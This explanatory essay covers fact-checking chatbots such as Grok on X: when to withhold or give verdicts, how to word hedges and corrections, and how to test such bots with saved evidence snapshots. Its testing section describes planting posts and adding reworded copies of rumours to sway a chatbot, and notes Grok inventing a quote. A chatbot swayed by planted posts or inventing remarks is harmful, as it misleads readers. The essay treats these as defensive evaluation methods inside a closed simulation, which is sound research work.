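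### What silence costs

In Wack and Warren's sample, Grok gave a clear verdict on 19,042 posts and judged 51.4% of them true. If it had withheld all of those verdicts, it would have left people doubting roughly as many true posts as false ones. Withholding would do limited harm if most of the posts people doubted were false, because readers would usually be right to stay doubtful.

These are Grok's judgments, so if Grok accepts claims too readily, the real share of true posts is lower. Counting requests instead of posts gives 46.9%, because people asked more often about the posts that Grok judged false. Wack and Warren used Perplexity's judgments to adjust that figure and got 50.2%, with a range of 46.3% to 54.3%. The adjustment makes a large error less likely but doesn't rule one out, since both models could be wrong in the same direction.

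Other evidence suggests that people need confirmations as well as corrections. Wack and Warren cite a meta-analysis of 67 experimental articles in which people were worse at recognising true news than false news. They also cite survey experiments in which measures against misinformation made people less willing to believe accurate reports. A chatbot that answers every uncertain question with a warning about misinformation could have the same effect.

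Professional fact-checkers seldom publish confirmations, but Wisconsin Watch, a news organisation, is an exception because readers choose its questions. It answers them with a plain yes or no, and 73.7% of its checks in the data that Wack and Warren examined rated the claim true.

People can also use the word "unverified" to discredit a true report. A town official who wants to hide a collapse could share a screenshot of Grok failing to verify a driver's photograph of it. Something similar happened when Grok couldn't find the source of Gavin Newsom's photographs of sleeping troops, and a user presented that failure as proof that the photographs were fake.

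Withholding a verdict can therefore do harm, and how much depends on the claim. Someone who asks whether an evacuation order is real needs an answer within minutes. If h = 3, b = 1 and c = 4, the threshold is only 0.2, so the chatbot should say which answer is more likely and link to the order. Someone who asks whether an actor is getting divorced can wait until tomorrow. A BBC and EBU toolkit for developers lists both refusing to answer legitimate news questions and using an over-confident tone as faults.

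### Wording a hedge

When the chatbot hedges, it has to say what is established, who established it, what is missing and when it last checked. Readers need to know the source to judge the evidence, and the time of the last check to tell whether the answer is out of date.

Suppose a post says that the Route 9 bridge has collapsed and that cars are in the river. At 8.40 a.m., the chatbot has found the driver's photograph of the gap and several copies of an unsourced rumour. A bad reply would be:

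> This is unverified. There are no credible reports of a bridge collapse. Be careful about sharing misinformation.

Every sentence leans towards "false", although the evidence leans the other way. The reply ignores the photograph and treats the lack of news reports as meaningful when reporters have had less than an hour. It gives no time, so someone could still use it against the driver in the afternoon. A better reply would be:

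> The reported collapse of the Route 9 bridge hasn't been confirmed as of 8.40 a.m. A driver's photo from the east bank appears to show a gap in the bridge, and I found no older copy of the photo. The county and the sheriff haven't commented, and nobody has confirmed that cars are in the river. It's too early to expect official reports, so the collapse may well be real. I'd avoid the bridge for now.

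This reply fits within 450 characters, as many of Grok's replies do. It separates the collapse from the claim about the cars, which has no evidence yet. It also explains what the lack of a statement means, which makes the reply harder to misuse. Someone can still crop a screenshot after the first sentence, so that sentence should include the time.

A hedged answer can also make a claim seem more likely to be true than the evidence supports. Most readers of "Reports say the bridge has collapsed, but details are still emerging" will remember the collapse, even though the sentence sounds cautious. The word "reports" doesn't help them if every report traces back to the same post. NewsGuard counts a false claim repeated with only a caveat as misinformation, which seems right.

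### The first minutes, hours and days

The right response changes as evidence arrives. The times below are suggestions for a claim about a sudden event, and a designer would have to adjust them after testing.

| Time since the claim appeared | Withhold a verdict if | Check again |
|---|---|---|
| First hour | The claim has only one origin that isn't the responsible authority, or repeated runs disagree | Every 10 minutes while people are asking |
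| Rest of the first day | The best-placed sources contradict one another, or have had no time to respond | After about 3, 7 and 17 hours |
| Following days | The evidence still falls short of the threshold | After two days and after a week |

In the first hour of a breaking story, the chatbot should normally hedge on claims that something has just happened, but it doesn't have to hedge on everything. If a photo shared as evidence that a bridge has fallen appeared in a 2019 article, the chatbot can say at once that the photo is old, while hedging on whether the bridge has fallen. It can also pass on an official warning and name the office that issued it.

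Some questions need caution for longer because their answers keep changing. In the BBC and EBU study, 47% of answers about the number of deaths in the Myanmar earthquake had significant problems other than sourcing, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. A chatbot should give a death toll only with its source and time, even days after the event. Mantzarlis advises against relying on a single Grok answer about fast-moving news, though he notes research suggesting that Grok's assessments may improve over time.

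After a few hours, the absence of reports begins to count as evidence against a collapse. Suppose the probability of a collapse starts at 20%, and news outlets would certainly report nothing if the bridge were standing. If it had fallen, there might be a 90% chance of no report after ten minutes, but only a 5% chance after six hours. Ten minutes of silence would then lower the probability of a collapse only to 18%. Six hours would lower it to about 1%, and the chatbot could call the claim false even with a threshold of 0.95. Silence would mean much less for a small footbridge that no newspaper would cover.

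The later checks in the table are timed to when Community Notes tend to appear. Among the queried posts that eventually displayed a note, 25% had one within 3.1 hours of the first request to Grok, 50% within 7.3 hours, 75% within 17.4 hours, 90% within 41.7 hours and 96.8% within a week. Most posts never display a note, so these checks should also look for new statements, reports and fact-checks.

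Some events should prompt a new check immediately, whatever the schedule. They include a statement by the responsible authority, the first report from a new origin, a published fact-check, and the deletion or correction of a source the chatbot used. A user's link to new evidence should also count, but an objection without evidence should not. A sudden rise in requests is a reason to check sooner because more people will read the answer. Checking every ten minutes for the first hour would cost $1.20 for six rounds, at the earlier estimate of 20 cents a round, however many people ask.

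When a chatbot rechecks a claim, it has to check its whole answer. Full Fact asked Grok whether the British prime minister had banned Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, from the United Kingdom. Grok correctly said no but attributed an invented remark to Mamdani. After Full Fact published its article, Grok dropped the remark but then denied that Mamdani was mayor. In other cases, Grok used new evidence to correct its answers about a fake picture of a Ryanair cabin window and a miscaptioned campaign video. These tests used the API, so the public bot may have answered differently.

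### Getting a changed verdict to people who saw the first

Suppose Grok says at 9 a.m. that the collapse didn't happen, and the county confirms at noon that it did. Answering the next person correctly doesn't correct the error for people who read the morning reply. Deleting that reply would stop new readers from seeing it, but it wouldn't alert earlier readers to the error, and anyone who saw a screenshot would have no original to compare it with.

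X could keep the old reply and place the correction above it in the same post. The correction should state the error, the new verdict and what changed: "Corrected at 12.10 p.m.: the bridge has collapsed, according to the county. An earlier version of this reply said the claim was false." Quote posts that embed the reply should show the corrected version too. If Grok gave the same wrong answer in 300 replies, all 300 need the correction.

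Most people won't return to the thread, so X should also notify the person who asked and everyone who liked, reposted, quoted or answered the reply. This list would usually be short, since most of Grok's replies have a small audience. For the few that spread widely, X could also notify people who had the reply on their screen long enough to read it. X should send these notices only when a verdict changes, because people will start to ignore them if every new detail triggers one.

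People who received a hedged answer also need to hear the outcome, including when the claim turns out to be true. Otherwise, a reader who saw "not confirmed" at 8.40 a.m. may keep doubting the driver. A short notice that the county has confirmed the collapse would end that doubt and vindicate the driver to the people who had questioned his photograph.

Screenshots of old verdicts are the hardest to correct. X can attach the correction to screenshots it finds by matching posts against Grok's past answers, but not to copies on other platforms. It should attach the same correction whether the person sharing the screenshot supports or disputes the old verdict, since the software may not be able to tell which.

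Better corrections also lower the threshold for giving a verdict in the first place. If they undo half the harm of a wrong verdict, *c* falls from 4 to 2, and with *b* = 1 and *h* = 0 the threshold falls from 0.8 to about 0.67. The company can justify the lower threshold only if it measures how many readers of the first verdict see the correction, because a correction that reaches one reader in ten barely reduces the harm.

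## Testing a fact-checking chatbot whose evidence keeps changing

A threshold of 0.8 is useful only if the company knows how often its chatbot's verdicts are wrong. That error rate is hard to measure because the evidence on X can change within an hour and the company can change the model at any time. The study by Renault, Mosleh and Rand is the fullest attempt so far.

### What Renault, Mosleh and Rand measured

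The researchers collected every English-language fact-check request to Grok and Perplexity on X between February and September 2025. They compared the two bots' ratings with each other and with those of professional fact-checkers. The study first appeared in December 2025, and its September 2026 version has two more authors, Lin and Pennycook, and a new title, *Fact-checking using AI*. The table compares the figures in the February 2026 version of *@Grok Is This True?* with those that Wack and Warren report from the September version.

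| | February 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-check requests | 1,671,841 | 1,555,275 |
| Posts that fact-checkers rated | 100 | 188 |
| Grok agreed with a fact-checker | 54.5% | 57.9% |
| Fact-checkers agreed with one another | 64.0% | 59.3% |

For the September version, the researchers hired three professional fact-checkers to rate 188 posts as false, uncertain or true. They included only posts that both Grok and Perplexity had answered, so the posts are not a random sample of everything people ask about.

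The requests aren't a representative sample of X. Rand reported that Republicans were 59% more likely to use Grok, while Democrats were 16% more likely to use Perplexity. Users from both parties asked more often about posts by Republicans, and both bots rated those posts inaccurate more often. Some requests are jokes. Renault and colleagues excluded about 5% of answers as humorous, whereas Wack and Warren's model classed 24.4% of the requests in their sample as rhetorical or as containing no question. Anyone who builds a test from real requests has to decide which of these to keep.

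On posts that both bots had rated, Grok and Perplexity agreed 52.6% of the time. On 13.6% of them, one bot called the post true and the other false. At least one bot must have been wrong each time, so their average rate of wrong verdicts across all the posts both had rated was at least 6.8%. This minimum doesn't depend on any human rater, but it leaves out every post that both bots got wrong.

When the researchers told participants in their survey experiment which model had written a fact-check, reactions to Grok split along party lines, but reactions to Perplexity did not. A correct verdict may therefore persuade fewer people if they know it came from Grok.

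The researchers also noticed that people proposed far fewer Community Notes after Grok's launch, though they did not claim that Grok was the cause. Indicator describes a second working paper, in which Zhou and Hou projected the trend from the three months before the launch and found that contributors, notes, ratings and requests for notes all fell below it. Other changes on X in the same months could have contributed. If Grok caused the decline, it is reducing the supply of Community Notes, one of its sources of evidence.

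### What 188 posts can establish

The figure rose from 54.5% to 57.9% when the researchers nearly doubled the number of rated posts, and a different sample will give a somewhat different result even if nothing else changes. Both versions cover requests from the same months, so the rise doesn't mean that Grok improved.

The standard error shows roughly how large such differences are likely to be. For 57.9% agreement on 188 posts, it is

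√(0.579 × 0.421/188) ≈ 0.036.

The 95% interval runs from about 51% to 65%, which is about 1.96 standard errors, or 7 percentage points, either side of the result. The true interval may be slightly narrower, because averaging over three fact-checkers removes some of the noise. The same calculation for the earlier sample of 100 posts gives about 10 points either side, so chance alone could explain the changes in both agreement rates.

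The February version described Grok's agreement as significantly lower than the agreement among fact-checkers, by 9.5 points. In the September version the gap is 1.4 points, far too small to show whether the bot or the experts did better. If the two rates were independent, it would take about 9,500 posts to reduce the gap's margin of error to 1.4 points. Fewer are needed when the bot and the experts rate the same posts, since a post that divides the experts is probably hard for the bot too, but 188 posts would still be too few unless the two rates were almost perfectly correlated.

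The sample shows that Grok agreed with the experts more often than the 33% expected from random guessing among three categories. It also rules out near-perfect agreement. But it provides little evidence about breaking news. If Grok had answered 20 of the 188 posts within an hour of the event, the margin of error for those posts would be about 22 percentage points either way.

### Agreement with fact-checkers is not accuracy

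When experts agree with one another only 59.3% of the time, even a perfect chatbot would often disagree with them. Suppose each fact-checker is right with probability *q*, mistakes are independent, and wrong ratings split evenly between the other two categories. Two fact-checkers then agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)²/2.

This equals 59.3% if *q* is about 0.75. A chatbot that was always right would therefore agree with a fact-checker 75% of the time. A chatbot with accuracy *a* would agree with probability 0.75*a* + 0.125(1 − *a*), which equals 57.9% if *a* is about 0.73. Under these assumptions, Grok would be right about 73% of the time and each expert about 75%.

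The assumption that mistakes are independent is doubtful. If Grok and two of the fact-checkers relied on the same mistaken news report, they would agree and all be wrong. Grok's accuracy could then be well below 73%.

The "uncertain" category also causes a problem because a fact-checker who rates a post weeks later can use reports that did not exist when Grok answered. If Grok called a ten-minute-old rumour uncertain and the fact-checker later called it true, their ratings would count as a disagreement, although both may have judged their evidence correctly. If Grok had guessed "true" without enough evidence, the ratings would count as an agreement.

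Community Notes are an imperfect standard too. *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026), citing the first version of the study, reports that when notes had deemed a post misleading, the bots called it true 21% to 28% of the time. Some of these verdicts were probably wrong, but in other cases the note may have objected only to missing context.

### What the gap between the bot and the API can show

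On the earlier sample of 100 posts, Rand reported that the API version of Grok 4 agreed with the fact-checkers 64% of the time, as often as they agreed with each other. The public bot agreed with them 55% of the time.

Unreliable X posts may not explain why the bot did worse. Grok 4 replaced Grok 3 only in July 2025, so an older model, perhaps with a different prompt, wrote many of the bot's answers. An API model searching the web months later may also find the article that settled the question.

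The gap suggests that a newer Grok model, in a different set-up, could match the experts more closely. To learn whether retrieval caused the gap, a tester would have to turn X search on and off while keeping everything else the same.

### Why an ordinary benchmark misleads

A benchmark is usually a fixed set of questions with known answers, and benchmarks for fact-checking chatbots often start from claims that someone has already debunked. NPR, for example, used NewsGuard's fact-check documents to help review chatbots' answers to its 30 questions. This is a reasonable way to test how chatbots handle known propaganda, but a chatbot with web search may find the published debunking and repeat it. The PolitiFact test has the same limitation, and the Stanford Cyber Policy Center notes that most of the test's claims predate the evaluation.

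Suppose a benchmark asks in December whether the Route 9 bridge collapsed in October. By then the county has published a report, and a simple search gives the right answer. The result doesn't show whether the chatbot would have answered a driver correctly at 8.40 that morning. Turning off web search doesn't solve the problem if the developer has since trained the model on news about the bridge.

Even if testers run the benchmark immediately, the evidence may change before they finish. If a tester asks one chatbot at 9 a.m. and another at noon, the second may do better only because county officials made a statement at 11. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the title of Full Fact's first report on its AI benchmark, fits this problem.

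Small differences between models can matter just as much. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) used the API in November 2025 to have several Grok models rate the credibility of the same ethnonationalist statement. Grok 4.1 Fast gave it an average of 74.8, the reasoning version of the same model gave it 50.5, and the older Grok 4 gave it 24.2. Testing a different model from the one the bot uses could therefore give very misleading results.

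The experiment also shows why tests need repeated runs. Across 20 runs, the reasoning version's scores ranged from 25 to 70, even though the researchers used the setting meant to minimise random variation. The statement being rated was ideological, so ratings of ordinary news claims might vary less.

### Replaying a claim against saved evidence

A better test would save the evidence pool several times after an event and make the chatbot answer from each saved copy, or snapshot. It could work like this:

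1. **Choose the claims early.** The tester selects claims when people begin asking about them, before anyone knows which are true. The tracker that Mantzarlis introduced could help to find them, but it covers only the most queried posts, so the tester should add a random sample of less popular ones.
2. **Save the pool.** For each claim, the tester saves the relevant posts, threads, web pages and Community Notes after 30 minutes, 2 hours, 6 hours, 24 hours and 3 days. Each snapshot also needs the like counts and rankings of that moment.
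3. **Settle the answer later.** People who haven't seen the chatbot's answers decide whether the claim was true, using everything that has since come out. They also judge whether each snapshot contained enough evidence for a verdict.
4. **Replay the claim.** The chatbot gets the original question and can search only the snapshot. Its clock shows the time of the snapshot, and its training data must end before the event.
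5. **Change one thing.** The tester repeats the test after removing copies, adding copies, adding planted posts, or adding the chatbot's own earlier answers.
6. **Repeat each run.** The tester asks the same question several times, then uses different wordings and threads.

A snapshot has to include much more than the posts Grok found the first time. Grok chooses its own search terms, and a new version might search for "Route 9 open" where the old one searched only for "bridge collapse". If the snapshot lacks the posts that match the new search, the search will return nothing, even though those posts were on X.

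With 100 claims, five snapshots, five versions of each snapshot and five repeats, the test needs 12,500 runs. If that is too many, the tester should cut repeats before claims, because five answers about one event are much less informative than one answer about each of five events.

The steps that add copies and planted posts must stay inside a closed simulation. Publishing a false post on X to see whether Grok treats it as true could deceive real people, and someone might share a screenshot of the post before the tester deletes it. The post would also change the evidence for everyone else who asked Grok about the same claim. Li and Bakker could test their AI note writer on the live platform because they were trying to publish accurate notes.

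A simulation can't capture everything an attacker might do. The tester has to guess how many likes a planted post would have received, so they should try it at several positions in the results, such as first, fifth and twentieth. A real attacker can also read the chatbot's answers and try again, which a snapshot doesn't reproduce. The tester can partly imitate this by having a second language model reword the planted post after each failure, without letting either model publish anything.

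### Five measures

A single accuracy score would combine errors with very different causes and costs. Five measures keep them apart.

The rate of wrong confident verdicts is the share of all runs in which the chatbot wrongly says "true" or "false". The tester should report it separately for true and false claims, because a chatbot that calls everything false could otherwise do well on a set made mostly of hoaxes.

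The rate of withheld verdicts is

(hedges + refusals)/all runs.

If 12 of the 100 runs give wrong verdicts and 30 end in hedges or refusals, the rate of withheld verdicts is 30% and the remaining 58 verdicts are right. A chatbot can avoid wrong verdicts by never giving a verdict, so neither rate means much without the other. The tester should also count how many verdicts were withheld when the snapshot had enough evidence to decide, since only those are failures.

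Consistency across askers is the probability that two people who ask about the same claim, at the same time, get the same kind of answer. If *n* people ask, and the numbers who hear "true", "false" and a hedge are *t*, *f* and *h*, it is

[t(t − 1) + f(f − 1) + h(h − 1)]/[n(n − 1)].

If a chatbot answers "true" to seven people, "false" to two and hedges to one, the score is (42 + 2 + 0)/90, or about 49%. The contradictory answers about the airport video that DFRLab collected would score poorly. A chatbot that repeats the same mistake to everybody scores 100%, so a high score doesn't mean the answers are accurate.

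The change when copies are added is

share of "true" verdicts with copies − share of "true" verdicts without copies.

Suppose the chatbot says "true" in 4 of 20 runs, and in 9 of 20 after the tester adds ten reworded copies of the rumour. That is a change of 25 percentage points, when it should be zero. Random variation will produce some change in a small number of runs, so the tester should average over many claims. The tester can use the same formula to measure the effect of planted posts and of the chatbot's own earlier answers.

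Time to correction is the time from when decisive evidence enters the pool to when the chatbot starts answering correctly and keeps doing so. In the Bondi Beach case, Grok was still occasionally giving the false name about five hours after the true one became public. Snapshots give only a range, such as "between 2 and 6 hours". The tester should report the median and the number of errors that the chatbot never corrected, because an average can't include those. Some errors will persist, as Full Fact found with errors that continued after it published its own articles about them.

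### Two systems compared

The table gives invented results for two chatbots on 100 claims. System A searches all of X for every request. System B relies on a short list of trusted accounts and websites and rarely searches again after its first answer.

| Invented example | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| After 30 minutes: right / wrong / withheld | 60 / 25 / 15 | 26 / 6 / 68 |
| After 6 hours: right / wrong / withheld | 88 / 6 / 6 | 72 / 14 / 14 |
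| After 3 days: right / wrong / withheld | 95 / 3 / 2 | 82 / 14 / 4 |
| All 300 answers: right / wrong / withheld | 243 / 34 / 23 | 180 / 34 / 86 |
| Consistency across askers | 71% | 88% |
| Change when ten copies are added | +18 points | +3 points |
| Median time to correction | 2 hours | 18 hours |

Both systems give 34 wrong verdicts, but A gives 63 more right ones, so it is more accurate overall and would rank higher on an ordinary benchmark. However, A makes 25 of its errors in the first half hour, when B makes only 6. B makes most of its errors later, because it doesn't detect that the evidence has changed.

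The choice between A and B depends on when people ask and how much harm an error does. With the earlier values of 1 for a right verdict, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for withholding, A scores 60 − 100 = −40 after 30 minutes and B scores 26 − 24 = 2. A scores 64 and B scores 16 after 6 hours, and A scores 83 and B scores 26 after 3 days.

Suppose the later requests divide equally between the two later snapshots. B is then the better system only if more than about 56% of all requests come in the first period. With a penalty of 9 for a wrong verdict, that threshold falls to about 42%. The median request in the study by Mei and colleagues came 7.8 hours after the opening post, which favours A for ordinary use. But after a shooting or a bridge collapse, far more people may ask in the first minutes.

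The company could use B's stricter rules in the first hour and A's repeated searches for the rest of the week. Readers can see the case for this combination in the five measures, but not in the overall scores of 81% and 60%.

### What the operator would have to release

Outsiders can run a rough version of this test now. At xAI's price of $5 per 1,000 posts, saving 500 posts per claim at each of five times would cost $1,250 for 100 claims. The tester could then paste the saved posts into the question and turn off live search. This would show how a model weighs the posts, but not which posts the public bot would have found. It would also miss the first snapshots of any claim that nobody noticed early enough.

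Testing the whole bot requires the company's records. For a random sample of public requests, the company would have to release the model version, the system prompt, the time, every search query, and the posts and pages returned, in order. The release would also have to include requests that Grok did not answer and replies that it later deleted. Without those, nobody can calculate how often Grok withholds a verdict. Wack and Warren recovered Grok's answers to only 75.3% of the requests in their original sample, and they note that a missing reply doesn't prove that Grok stayed silent.

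Testers would also need a private copy of the deployed bot that can search a snapshot instead of the live platform. The public API doesn't offer this, since its built-in X search returns current posts.

Privacy limits what the company can publish. Wack and Warren released post identifiers and labels but no text or usernames, so other researchers have to fetch the posts again. This protects people who delete their posts, but it can't reliably recreate a snapshot of the evidence. By August 2026, 11.5% of the posts users had asked about in January and February were no longer available, and the like counts on the remaining posts had changed. The deleted posts may include the rumours that misled the chatbot.

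A secure research system would be better. Approved researchers could run tests on the full snapshots without copying them, and the company could erase the snapshots after a fixed period. Delaying access by some weeks would make the records less useful to anyone planning an attack, because rankings and prompts may have changed by then. If the company refused even that, an independent auditor could run the tests on the company's premises and publish the five measures for each snapshot, along with the number of claims and the model version.
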